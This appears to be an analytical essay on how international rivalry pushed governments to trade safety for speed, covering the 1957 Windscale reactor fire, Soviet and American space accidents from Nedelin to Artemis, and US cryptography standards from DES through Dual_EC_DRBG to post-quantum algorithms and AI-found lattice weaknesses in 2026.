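Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. Less than a month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb design hundreds of times more powerful, and Britain was behind again. In 1954 Churchill's government decided to build its own hydrogen bomb. Norman Dombey and Eric Grove argued in the London Review of Books in 1992 that the aims were political from the start: prestige and a special nuclear relationship with the United States.

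This time Britain had a deadline, because in 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union began preliminary talks about banning nuclear tests, and a ban would have left Britain unable to show that its bomb worked. The bomb programme needed tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. There was no time to build a new reactor to make it, so the existing reactors at Windscale produced it from cartridges of lithium-magnesium alloy placed among the uranium.

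To produce more, the plant changed the cartridges. The first rods were half an inch across. Their replacements were slightly thicker and had two aluminium cans with a layer of lead between them. In December 1956 the plant adopted a one-inch rod with only one can. Its cross-section was about four times that of the first rods, so each cartridge could hold much more of a material that burns easily.

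The lithium absorbed neutrons, so the operators had to add slightly enriched uranium to keep the reaction going. A reactor designed to make plutonium for a small number of atomic bombs was now also irradiating lithium, with different fuel, and had been running longer than the five years its builders intended.

### Stored energy and the fire

Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place. The displaced atoms store energy and can release it suddenly as heat when they slip back. This stored energy is called Wigner energy, after the physicist Eugene Wigner, who discovered the effect during the wartime bomb project.

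In September 1952 the first pile heated up while it was shut down, and smoke came out of the core. The smoke came from burning lubricating oil, but the heat came from Wigner energy. Closing the piles would have delayed the weapons programme by up to four years. The operators instead began *annealing* the graphite, which meant heating the core so that displaced atoms gradually returned to their places and released their energy under control.

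Annealing became harder over the years because some pockets of graphite kept their energy and needed higher temperatures to release it. The plant still doubled how much it let the reactors run between anneals. A manager asked for enough thermometers to measure temperatures throughout the core, and received 66 for the graphite and 20 for the uranium. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the operators' only formal written guidance was a memo of fewer than 100 words.

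The operators began another anneal of the first pile on 7 October 1957. The next morning most of the thermometers showed falling temperatures, and the physicist on duty decided to heat the core again. They had waited about seven hours before this second heating. In 1954 and 1955 they had waited 24 hours, until every thermometer showed a fall, and in 1956 they had gone ahead when all but one did.

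By the afternoon of 10 October the fuel in some channels was glowing red. The fire spread to about 120 channels. Men pushed at the cartridges with steel rods and then scaffolding poles. Carbon dioxide had no noticeable effect. The next morning Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, had water pumped into the core, although this risked an explosion. He then shut off the fans, and the fire died down.

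*Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* puts the release of iodine-131 at 1,800 terabecquerels, or about 49,000 curies. That is six times as much as the American Green Run released in 1949. The filters caught much of the radioactive dust, but much of the iodine escaped as vapour. The authorities banned milk from an area that eventually covered about 500 square kilometres. Russell cites estimates of 100 to 240 cancer deaths, which were calculated rather than counted from patients. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a scientific review, reports that studies up to 2020 found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer among the people most exposed. The milk ban may partly explain this.

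### What caused the fire

William Penney, who led Britain's bomb design, chaired the inquiry. His team interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October that the second heating was the main cause, because the operators had applied it too soon and too rapidly. The team thought the heating had most probably burst a can of uranium, which then burned in the air, but could not rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge had failed first. Lorna Arnold, the Atomic Energy Authority's official historian, concluded decades later that the precise cause was still unclear.

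How directly the bomb deadline contributed to the fire depends on what started it. If it was a tritium cartridge, the cartridge was in the pile, with one can instead of two, because of the rush to beat a test ban. If it was uranium, the deadline contributed less directly, through the need for bomb material that had kept the piles running despite the known danger of Wigner energy. In either case there is good evidence of a general hurry. The evidence that anyone hurried the second heating for the sake of the bomb is much weaker, and none of the inquiry's four main conclusions mentions the weapons timetable. But to blame the timetable, Penney would have had to criticise the demands of his own programme, which used Windscale's plutonium.

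Inexperience, poor instruments and divided responsibility for safety also contributed. Serious reactor accidents happened in that period even without a race. In December 1952 a research reactor at Chalk River in Canada partly melted, though Canada was not building a bomb.

### The secret report and the agreement

The fire came at an awkward moment for Harold Macmillan, who had become prime minister in January 1957. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik six days before the fire, and the shock made the US government more willing to work with its allies. On 24 October, two weeks after the fire, President Eisenhower and Macmillan authorised a meeting at which British weapons scientists would show the Americans what they had achieved. Penney delivered his report on the fire two days later.

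The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, wanted to publish the accident report in full. Macmillan admired its "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness" but kept it secret because he feared it would shake public confidence and knew it might damage his new understanding with Washington. In November the government published a shorter paper, which blamed poor instruments and errors of judgement by the staff. Arnold's history contradicts the criticism of the staff, according to Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out*. The full text became public only in January 1988 and was reprinted in 2017 as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

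The Soviet government kept quiet for even longer about the explosion at Mayak, which happened less than two weeks before the Windscale fire. It did not officially acknowledge the explosion until 1989, according to IOP Publishing's *journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. The British government at least admitted its accident and explained part of it within a month, and in 1960 a new inspectorate began to regulate nuclear sites. But an alliance can give a government a reason for secrecy just as a rivalry can, and Britain had such a reason because it needed to look competent to the country whose help it wanted.

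Congress amended the McMahon Act in the summer of 1958 to allow nuclear cooperation with an ally that had made "substantial" progress of its own. On 3 July the two governments signed an agreement under which the United States gave Britain detailed designs for hydrogen bombs. Dombey and Grove think Britain's progress was partly a bluff, because its tests in the spring of 1957 fell well short of a real hydrogen bomb. They date the first true one to April 1958, while the later official history dates it to November 1957, a month after the fire.

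### Status, secrets or the Soviet threat

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe use Britain to illustrate the role of enmity in their model. They write that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up, whereas Russia might. They are describing present-day relations, so the 1950s do not directly refute them. But Britain had already made a similar trade to catch up with an American weapon, when the two countries were allies.

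One explanation is that a reactor fire in north-west England would mainly hurt Britain, whereas the model sets enmity against a disaster that ruins both sides. Suppose the harm to Britain from missing the deadline is only 0.05, on a scale where the harm from a shared disaster is 1, and hurrying cuts the chance of missing it by half. Hurrying is then worth 0.025. If the harm from an accident is 0.1, Britain gains by hurrying as long as the risk of one is below 25 per cent. If the accident would be a shared disaster, the limit is 2.5 per cent. A friendly state with a modest prize in view can therefore take large risks with its own people while still avoiding such risks to other countries.

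The gains from a technology race may have little to do with hostility between the competitors. Penney said that making an atomic bomb was the test of "a first-class power", and that failing it would mean a serious loss of prestige. Churchill thought that Britain could not keep its influence without the most up-to-date weapons. Access to American secrets had even more practical value, and Britain could get it only by showing that it had secrets of its own. The American lead therefore gave Britain a reason to hurry, even though Britain would have come to no harm if its ally had won the race.

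Stafford and colleagues allow for this, noting that what they call enmity is "equally a measure of the degree of desperation" to win. But this wider meaning makes the model harder to test. If we infer desperation whenever a government cuts corners, no case could count against the model. A fair test would need to measure the desire for status or access separately, before looking at how much risk the government took.

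The Soviet threat is the main rival explanation. British leaders feared that the United States might return to isolation and leave them to face an aggressor alone, and in 1946 the chiefs of staff estimated that Britain would need 200 bombs by 1957. Without the Soviet Union, Britain might not have wanted a hydrogen bomb at all. But the threat explains the timing less well. American hydrogen bombs already deterred a Soviet attack, if Britain could rely on them, and Britain rushed to make tritium because of a proposed test ban that would have bound the Soviet Union too. A ban would have done most harm to Britain's standing and its bargaining position in Washington.

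Events after the agreement also count against the Soviet threat as a complete explanation. Dombey and Grove write that Britain had less reason to rush into producing hydrogen bombs once the United States was willing to supply them under American control. The Soviet threat had not shrunk, and Sputnik had made it look worse. But the American bombs also met part of Britain's military need, so this evidence cannot fully separate the desire for access from the fear of attack. It does suggest that prestige alone was not enough to keep up the pace, since bombs under American control brought Britain little prestige.

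The Comet is closer to a case of Britain seeking status without a Soviet threat, because Britain was competing with American firms for customers. But the evidence that rivalry made the Comet unsafe is weaker than the evidence of haste at Windscale. Together, the two cases make it plausible that a state will take risks to keep up with a friendly state, but they do not show how much risk Britain would have taken without an enemy.

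The United States could have removed much of the pressure on Britain earlier by sharing what it knew. After the fire, Britain closed both piles permanently. Under an extension of the 1958 agreement, it began sending plutonium to the United States in exchange for enriched uranium and tritium.

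## The race to the Moon

Prestige was the main American reason for going to the Moon, whereas it was only one of Britain's reasons for hurrying to build a hydrogen bomb. The race had a clear end point, the first landing of a person, and the United States was more powerful overall than the Soviet Union throughout. Both governments still took risks with their own people that they could have reduced by waiting.

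### How Sputnik looked like a power transition

Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957, was little more than a radio transmitter with a three-week battery. Soviet engineers had built it in a month to get ahead of the Americans. The US Army could have launched a satellite in 1956, but President Eisenhower preferred Vanguard, a slower project that used a research rocket and so looked less military. In *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, Barnhart (2022) recounts that American officials learned nothing new from Sputnik about Soviet missiles. The launch even helped the United States, which was secretly developing spy satellites, by setting a precedent for flying satellites over other countries.

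This was a small shift in who led one technology, and the Soviet economy never came close to four fifths of the size of America's. Many people thought overall power was shifting too, because the Soviet Union seemed to be catching up everywhere. It had matched the American atomic bomb in four years and the hydrogen bomb in nine months, the public believed in a missile gap, and analysts overestimated Soviet economic growth. In one survey, 59 per cent of French respondents expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science by 1970, and 18 per cent expected the United States to.

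Politicians and journalists seem to have been more alarmed than the American public. A Gallup poll a week after the launch found that only half of respondents were surprised that the Soviets had been first. But the Democrats saw a way to attack a Republican president, and Senator Lyndon Johnson held public hearings on how the country had fallen behind.

Eisenhower thought a race in space would be wasteful, but he soon gave in to some of the pressure. Scientists had warned of technical problems with the Vanguard rocket, but its launch had already slipped once, and Eisenhower made it clear that he would not accept another delay. The rocket exploded two seconds after liftoff on 6 December 1957, without killing anyone. The link between rivalry and the ignored warning is unusually clear in this case because the Secretary of Defense remarked on the new emphasis on "psychological factors" in the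 timing of the launch.

### Racing for prestige

In Barnhart's account, a state has prestige when everyone thinks that everyone else thinks it has some admired quality. An achievement therefore brings prestige only if few others can match it, many people see it and non-experts understand it. A secret weapon may make a state safer but cannot bring it prestige. Barnhart argues that a prestige race begins when a slightly lower-ranked state succeeds in a field on which the leading state bases its claim to lead. The leading state tends to react late, because it is content with things as they are, and then to spend too much.

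American policy after Sputnik fits this well. By 1960 the United States had launched more satellites than the Soviet Union, and more sophisticated ones, but got little credit for them abroad. After Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, President Kennedy looked for a dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. In May he proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. He told his science advisers in 1962, "I am not that interested in space," and said that only beating the Russians justified the expense. At its height the space effort took more than 4 per cent of the federal budget.

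*Apollo and Ming Fleets* (2015) compares the Moon programme with China's great voyages of the fifteenth century and argues that leaders of hegemonic powers fund costly symbols to make their rank look legitimate. If so, a hegemon that fears decline may spend money on symbols when shared safety rules would do more good.

The United States had been racing to the Moon for three years before the Soviet government formally committed itself to a lunar landing in August 1964.

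Barnhart does not discuss accidents, but the argument has implications for them. Coming second earns little prestige, so governments have a reason to hurry. A public failure also damages prestige, as Eisenhower found when Khrushchev offered American rocket engineers the technical assistance meant for underdeveloped countries. A government that can hide its failures has less to fear from them, and the Soviet government hid nearly all its own.

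### The Nedelin catastrophe

The deadliest accident of these years involved the R-16, a missile the Soviet Union was developing as an answer to the American Atlas. Its first launch was due in July 1961. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, moved the launch up to before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

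On 23 October a propellant leak delayed the launch by a day. Nedelin's commission ordered workers to repair the missile with its tanks full, although its propellants were toxic and ignited on contact with each other. The next evening, half an hour before the scheduled launch time, a control fault started the second-stage engine, which ignited the fuel below it. About 200 people were still near the pad. Counts of the deaths range from 78 to 165. Nedelin was among the dead, and RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* puts his chair within 20 metres of the rocket.

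Rivalry explains why the Soviet Union wanted the R-16 missile, and it probably explains some of the hurry. The existing Soviet long-range missile was a poor weapon, and Khrushchev had just boasted that Soviet factories were turning out rockets like sausages. The Kremlin also reportedly telephoned twice that day to ask when the R-16 would fly. But the deadline came from a Soviet anniversary, not from anything the Americans were about to do. Haste also doesn't explain why so many people were at the pad, since clearing it would have taken minutes. Nedelin had scoffed at the suggestion that he leave.

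The explosion directly affected Vostok, the spacecraft that would carry Gagarin, because Nedelin also chaired its commission and many of the same organisations worked on both projects. Soviet leaders had approved a crewed flight for December 1960, early enough to beat the American Mercury programme. The disaster and two failed Vostok tests that December made this impossible. The commission then required two successful automated flights of the final version before it would risk a cosmonaut.

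Like the Soviet Union, NASA accepted a delay to test its rocket again when the race was closest. After a rocket carrying a chimpanzee flew too fast in January 1961, the agency's engineers insisted on one more uncrewed test in March. Without that test, Alan Shepard could have reached space before Gagarin.

### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967 a cabin fire killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee while they were rehearsing a countdown in their Apollo spacecraft. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and it contained a lot of nylon and Velcro, which burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the hot gas held it shut.

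Engineers knew about the hazard. A fire in an oxygen-rich US Navy chamber had killed two divers in 1965, and in 1966 a General Electric manager wrote to NASA about the danger of fire in the Apollo cabin. But NASA had used pure oxygen on every Mercury and Gemini flight without a fire, and using it made the spacecraft lighter and simpler. The official review found that nobody had classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel.

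The Apollo 1 crew were due to launch within four weeks, and Kennedy's deadline was less than three years away. Gene Kranz, a NASA flight director, later recalled telling his staff that they had cared too much about the schedule. The United States had set that schedule to beat the Soviet Union, so rivalry contributed indirectly to the fire. But complacency after years of safe flights explains the use of pure oxygen in the cabin at least as well as rivalry does.

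NASA then stopped crewed flights for more than twenty months. Engineers replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin on the launch pad.

### Soyuz 1

The Soviet Union had its own disaster less than three months later. Its new spacecraft, Soyuz, had made no fully successful automated flight. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* reports that of the three uncrewed craft, one blew up before re-entry, one never left the ground and the third came back with a hole in its base. On 14 April 1967 engineers reported at least 101 faults in the two Soyuz craft they were preparing. Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary the next day that he was not fully confident of success but saw no strong enough reason to object.

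Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1 on 23 April. A second craft with three men was to follow the next day and dock with his, and two of them would then cross over to Soyuz 1. One of Komarov's solar panels failed to open, so controllers cancelled the second launch and told him to come home. His main parachute jammed in its container, the reserve tangled with the smaller parachute already trailing above him, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

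The official inquiry concluded that the higher pressure inside the cabin had squeezed the parachute container. The hole in the third test craft had let the pressure equalise, so its flight could not have revealed the fault. Another automated flight with an intact capsule might well have revealed it. The second Soyuz probably had the same defect, in which case the broken solar panel saved three lives.

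At least three officials had objected to the launch. The Space Review reports that majority votes overruled them, although none had suspected the parachute. It attributes the rush to the nearly two years since the last Soviet crewed flight, the approach of May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution, and a system that discouraged dissent. NASA had flown ten Gemini crews during that gap, so embarrassment at falling behind is a plausible motive. But RussianSpaceWeb reports only a widespread belief that political leaders pressed for a spectacular flight, which is weaker evidence than a written order.

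After Komarov's death, James Webb, the head of NASA, asked whether the two countries could have saved lives by cooperating. *The Partnership*, a history of the later joint flight, notes that both still cared more about competing. The Soviet Union had kept secret the death of Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, in an oxygen fire in 1961. News of his death might have alarmed NASA, though the agency could already have learned from American fires.

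Soviet engineers redesigned the parachute container, and both countries resumed crewed flights in October 1968. NASA therefore lost little ground during its long pause, but it could not have known in January 1967 that the Soviet Union would soon have to pause too.

### Apollo 8

In August 1968 NASA managers proposed sending the second crewed Apollo flight around the Moon. It would be the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket. On its previous flight, in April, the rocket had shaken violently, two engines had shut down early and a third had failed to restart. Engineers had found the causes and tested fixes on the ground, but they did not test them on another uncrewed flight.

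The Apollo 8 crew would also travel without a lunar module, the landing craft, because it was behind schedule. They would have no backup for the single engine that had to get them out of lunar orbit. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew survived by using their lunar module as a lifeboat. The same failure on Apollo 8 would have killed the crew.

NASA had two reasons to hurry. Waiting for the lunar module would have wasted months and endangered Kennedy's deadline. American intelligence also thought the Soviet Union might soon send a crew around the Moon, and in September a Soviet craft made the trip with tortoises aboard. Frank Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, recalled being told of the intelligence when his superiors offered him the flight. It is hard to say which reason counted for more, since the lunar module's delay would have justified the change of plan even without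 a Soviet threat.

Apollo 8 flew in December 1968 and went almost perfectly. It still fits the definition of unsafe deployment, because NASA could have reduced known hazards by waiting for another Saturn V test and for the lunar module. But the flight also gave NASA practice in navigating to the Moon, which made the later landing safer.

### After the landing

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. NASA's share of federal spending had peaked in 1966 and fell to about 1 per cent by 1975, and the agency cancelled three planned landings. The cuts had begun before Apollo 11 landed, so the end of the race was not their only cause, but it removed the best argument against the cuts.

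In July 1975 an Apollo and a Soyuz docked in orbit. To prepare, each side had to show the other how its spacecraft worked, and Soviet engineers explained how three cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11 in 1971, when a valve let the air out of their cabin. Webb had wanted this kind of exchange in 1967. The end of the race made it easier, but relations between the two governments had also improved.

Deaths continued after the race ended. The three men who died on Soyuz 11 wore no pressure suits, because the cabin was too small for all three to wear them. In 1980, an explosion during fuelling for a routine satellite launch at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, killed 48 people, although that type of rocket had been flying for sixteen years.

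The American comparison is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in its booster rockets had let hot gas through. Engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and knew that cold stiffened the rubber. The night before the launch they advised NASA not to fly below 12°C. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and the shuttle took off at about 2°C.

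No rival was close behind the American shuttle. The Soviet shuttle did not fly until 1988, and then only once, without a crew. The presidential commission that investigated Challenger found that NASA was under pressure to fly more often. It flew nine times in 1985 and was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a cheap way into space, but it could be cheap only if it flew often. Europe's Ariane rocket provided some commercial competition, but the main pressure came from NASA's own promises.

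The Challenger disaster suggests that rivalry does not explain every ignored warning. NASA lost no one on eleven crewed Apollo flights and lost a crew on the twenty-fifth shuttle flight, but there were too few accidents to show that either programme was safer.

### The return to the Moon

Congress responded to the Apollo 1 fire by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which still reports on NASA's risks. In February 2026 the panel judged NASA's plan for Artemis III "high risk". The mission was to be the first crewed Moon landing since 1972. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* explains that it depended on too many things working for the first time, including new spacesuits, refuelling in space and SpaceX's Starship lander. The panel wanted to be sure that schedule pressure would not override efforts to reduce risk. It also asked for technical authority independent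 of cost and schedule, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

Two days after the panel published its report, NASA changed the plan. Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit and practise docking with landers from SpaceX, Blue Origin or both, and Artemis IV will attempt the landing. The panel's "high risk" verdict therefore applies to a plan that NASA has dropped, but the target for the landing is still 2028. *NASA abruptly adds a new step to its path to moon landing* (Wattles, 2026) quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying "We didn’t go right to Apollo 11." Isaacman presented the extra flight as a way to speed up the programme.

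Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. The landers are the main difficulty. *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* noted that month that nobody had yet transferred supercold fuel between spacecraft in orbit, which both lander designs require. NASA also wants each lander to land on the Moon and take off again without a crew before it carries astronauts. *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reported that Isaacman told staff in September that Artemis III was about three months late and that summer 2027 was the best case. In October NASA said it would choose between the two landers based on tests.

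China plans to land two astronauts before 2030. One Long March 10 rocket will launch the lander and another the crew, and the two craft will dock in lunar orbit. Universe Today's *China Unveils Their Plan for a Crewed Moon Landing* describes a cautious sequence, in which each vehicle flies near Earth before going to the Moon and flies without a crew before carrying one. Exame's *Até 2030, dois astronautas chineses podem pisar na Lua* (2026) reports that a full uncrewed rehearsal is to include landing, take-off and docking. But IANS's *China targets manned moon landing by 2030, outlines testing tasks ahead* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the programme's spokesman acknowledged a heavy workload, unproven technologies and a tight schedule of test flights. Unlike the United States, China has no panel that publicly criticises its programme, so outsiders know less about what worries its engineers.

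NASA chief Isaacman calls the competition with China a "new space race", much closer than the first. In Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* (2026), he promises not to compromise safety but cites the nine months between Apollo 7 and Apollo 11 as a model. Those months included the gamble on Apollo 8 and followed a twenty-month halt during which NASA rebuilt its spacecraft.

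Prestige is again part of the motive. People's Daily's *China to accelerate lunar mission plans this year* (2026) says that a landing would greatly raise China's standing in space. By Barnhart's reasoning, it should bring less prestige than the first landing did, because China would be the second country to achieve one. CNAS (2017), an American think tank, argued that if the United States lost ground in space, it would now also lose resources and strategic opportunities. Neither the resources nor the opportunities depend on who lands next, so the new race has a less obvious end point than the old one.

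## Cryptography from the Data Encryption Standard to post-quantum standards

A government that leads in code-breaking does better to hide its lead, whereas it would want the world to see a lead in a race to the Moon. If other states learn that it can read their ciphers, they will change them. The government may even prefer the ciphers in common use to stay weak, although its own citizens use them too.

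The United States has had a conflict of interest over encryption since the 1970s. Its National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, sets the ciphers that federal agencies use for unclassified information, and companies worldwide adopt them. A good standard cipher is the kind of public good that hegemonic stability theory expects a hegemon to supply, but supplying it reduces the hegemon's ability to read other countries' messages.

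### Keys and key length

A *cipher* scrambles a message using a method that anyone may know and a *key* that outsiders do not have. The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. An eavesdropper can always try every possible key, but each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has far too many for any computer to try. *Public-key* ciphers, which let strangers communicate securely, rely on mathematical problems instead. In RSA, as CircleID's *Two More Crypto Holes* (2017) explains, the user publishes the product of two large prime numbers and keeps the primes secret. Anyone who can work out the primes can read the messages. Key lengths are not comparable between the two kinds of cipher, and a 512-bit RSA key is much weaker than a 128-bit key for an ordinary cipher.

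### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher that government and business could both use. It chose a design from IBM, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys. The NSA also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.

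The tables at the heart of DES were unusually good, though many academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a flaw in them. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful new technique for attacking ciphers, and DES resisted it well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, then revealed that IBM had known about the technique in 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, partly because publication would have weakened America's advantage in cryptography.

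Coppersmith's account links an omitted precaution to international rivalry more directly than most of the evidence on reactors and rockets does, although he published it twenty years after the event. The omitted precaution was a warning to designers of other ciphers, who did not know that they needed to protect against the attack, as DES already did.

The short key was a more obvious weakness. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. Few organizations other than the NSA could have afforded one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it would have needed nine days to try them all. NIST withdrew DES in 2005, according to HS Today's *Federal Partnership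 for Interoperable Communications (FPIC) Releases the Transition to Advanced Encryption*.

IBM could have supplied a longer key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, so the 56-bit key was not chosen for lack of time. The NSA did not use DES for classified information, so the government's most important secrets did not depend on it.

### Export limits and what they left behind

American law treated most encryption as a munition until 1996. For much of the 1990s, firms could easily export products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits, or 512 bits for RSA. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for foreigners. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one of the 40-bit keys in eight days using idle computers at his institute.

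The US government was trying to keep strong encryption for its own citizens, but the internet made that difficult. An American website that wanted foreign visitors had to accept weak keys as well as strong ones. The government lifted most of its export limits in 2000, but the weak option stayed in much of the world's software because hardly anyone went back to remove it.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let someone who controlled the connection between a visitor and a website make both use export-strength RSA keys, even if both could use much stronger ones. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were initially exposed, including the NSA's public site. Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, which exploited remaining support for export-strength keys in a different method of agreeing keys and affected about 8 per cent of the million most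 popular websites.

Serious flaws also survive for years without any government wanting them. CircleID describes a flaw in Wi-Fi security that nobody noticed for 13 years, although billions of devices used the protocol. Mathematicians had proved the protocol correct, but their proof did not cover the situation in which it failed. By contrast, everyone knew from the start that the export ciphers were weak. CircleID takes the Wi-Fi case as a warning against giving governments built-in access to encrypted messages, because experts who overlooked an accidental opening for 13 years may well misjudge a deliberate one.

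### The Advanced Encryption Standard

NIST took a very different approach to replacing DES when, in 1997, it invited cryptographers worldwide to submit designs. It accepted fifteen for public examination, and the competing teams had an incentive to find faults in each other's work. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and a year later it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

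The NSA approved AES for classified information in 2003. In a presentation for the agency, Stern (2026) still lists the 256-bit version among the ciphers for national security systems. The American government therefore relies on a foreign design that anyone may study and use to protect its own secrets, which is close to what hegemonic stability theory predicts.

NIST's careful selection of a replacement for DES took almost five years, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a DES key partway through. Many users applied DES three times over as a stopgap. NIST could take its time because no foreign competitor was pressing it to finish, but everyone who kept using ordinary DES in the meantime was relying on a broken cipher.

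### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys. In 2006 NIST published four approved methods of generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. The next year Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, researchers at Microsoft, pointed out that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret number that made its output predictable. NIST left the method in the standard. RSA Security had already made it the default in a popular toolkit for programmers.

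In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it dropped it in 2014.

American officials use the phrase "nobody but us" for weaknesses that they think only the United States can exploit. A secret number seems to meet that condition better than a short key, because a rival cannot find it just by buying faster computers. But the design of Dual_EC_DRBG allowed anyone who could replace a constant used with it to create a new secret number, without needing the NSA's. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had changed the firewalls' constant in 2012 to read supposedly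 private traffic. Later press reports blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government.

### When a weak standard pays

The same government might weaken one standard and strengthen another because the loss it risks has grown. Suppose that reading foreign messages through a weak standard is worth 6 to the front-runner, and that it would lose 20 if a rival used the weakness against it. The expected benefit exceeds the expected loss as long as the chance of a rival doing so is below 30 per cent. If the front-runner's economy moves online and the possible loss rises to 60, that limit falls to 10 per cent.

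In 1977 few organisations could build a machine to break DES, and little American commerce depended on encryption. Over the next twenty years, a rival became more likely to break DES and could do more damage by breaking it, while the key stayed at 56 bits. This may explain why the government accepted a strong cipher in 1997 after limiting the strength of DES in 1977. Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption by then, so a weak American standard would have brought in less intelligence.

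The front-runner in this example counts only its own losses, so a further loss of 40 to other countries from a weak standard would not affect its decision. A hegemon can therefore create a shared weakness even when it judges its own interests correctly. It can also misjudge them, and Dual_EC_DRBG looks like such a mistake. The weakness reached American equipment, and its exposure gave other governments a reason to distrust NIST's later standards.

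### Post-quantum standards and China's alternative

A large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind RSA and the other main public-key ciphers. Researchers have known this since the 1990s, as the Associated Press notes in WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, though for a long time nobody was sure that anyone would build one. In 2015, the NSA first acknowledged publicly that it was time to act, in an announcement discussed in The National Interest's *How the NSA Is Moving Toward a Quantum-Resilient Future*. NIST ran another open contest, and in August 2024 published its first three *post-quantum* standards, which should resist both ordinary and quantum computers.

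Two of these standards are based on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures that prove who sent a message. Stern's presentation lists both for national security systems. An agency that knew of a flaw in them would be endangering its own government's secrets. This gives foreigners some reassurance that the standards are sound, though less if the agency believed nobody else could find the flaw.

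China has long had its own standard algorithms, SM2, SM3 and SM4. In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited proposals from around the world for a separate set of post-quantum algorithms. Distrust of American standards and a wish for technological independence are both plausible reasons. Separate standards make it less likely that a single mathematical discovery will expose everyone at once. But they also divide the attention of the few people able to find flaws, and the United States has less influence over an algorithm it did not select.

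### What AI found in 2026

AI systems began to find flaws in post-quantum designs while governments were still choosing among them. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the attack cut the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, equivalent to taking 26 bits off a key. HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day. The discovery did no damage because nobody was relying on HAWK.

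People had found such flaws without AI. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, another candidate, with an ordinary computer in about an hour. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is now choosing the ciphers it will use for decades.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, all produced by an unreleased Claude model. The main one gives a quantum algorithm for some problems about *structured* lattices, whose regular patterns make ciphers such as ML-KEM more efficient. The other three strengthen the case for *unstructured* lattices, which are slower to use. Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to outside cryptographers, who published their verdict the same day through the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Their *Initial Assessment of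 Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that at the key sizes in the NIST standards, the new algorithm would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical.

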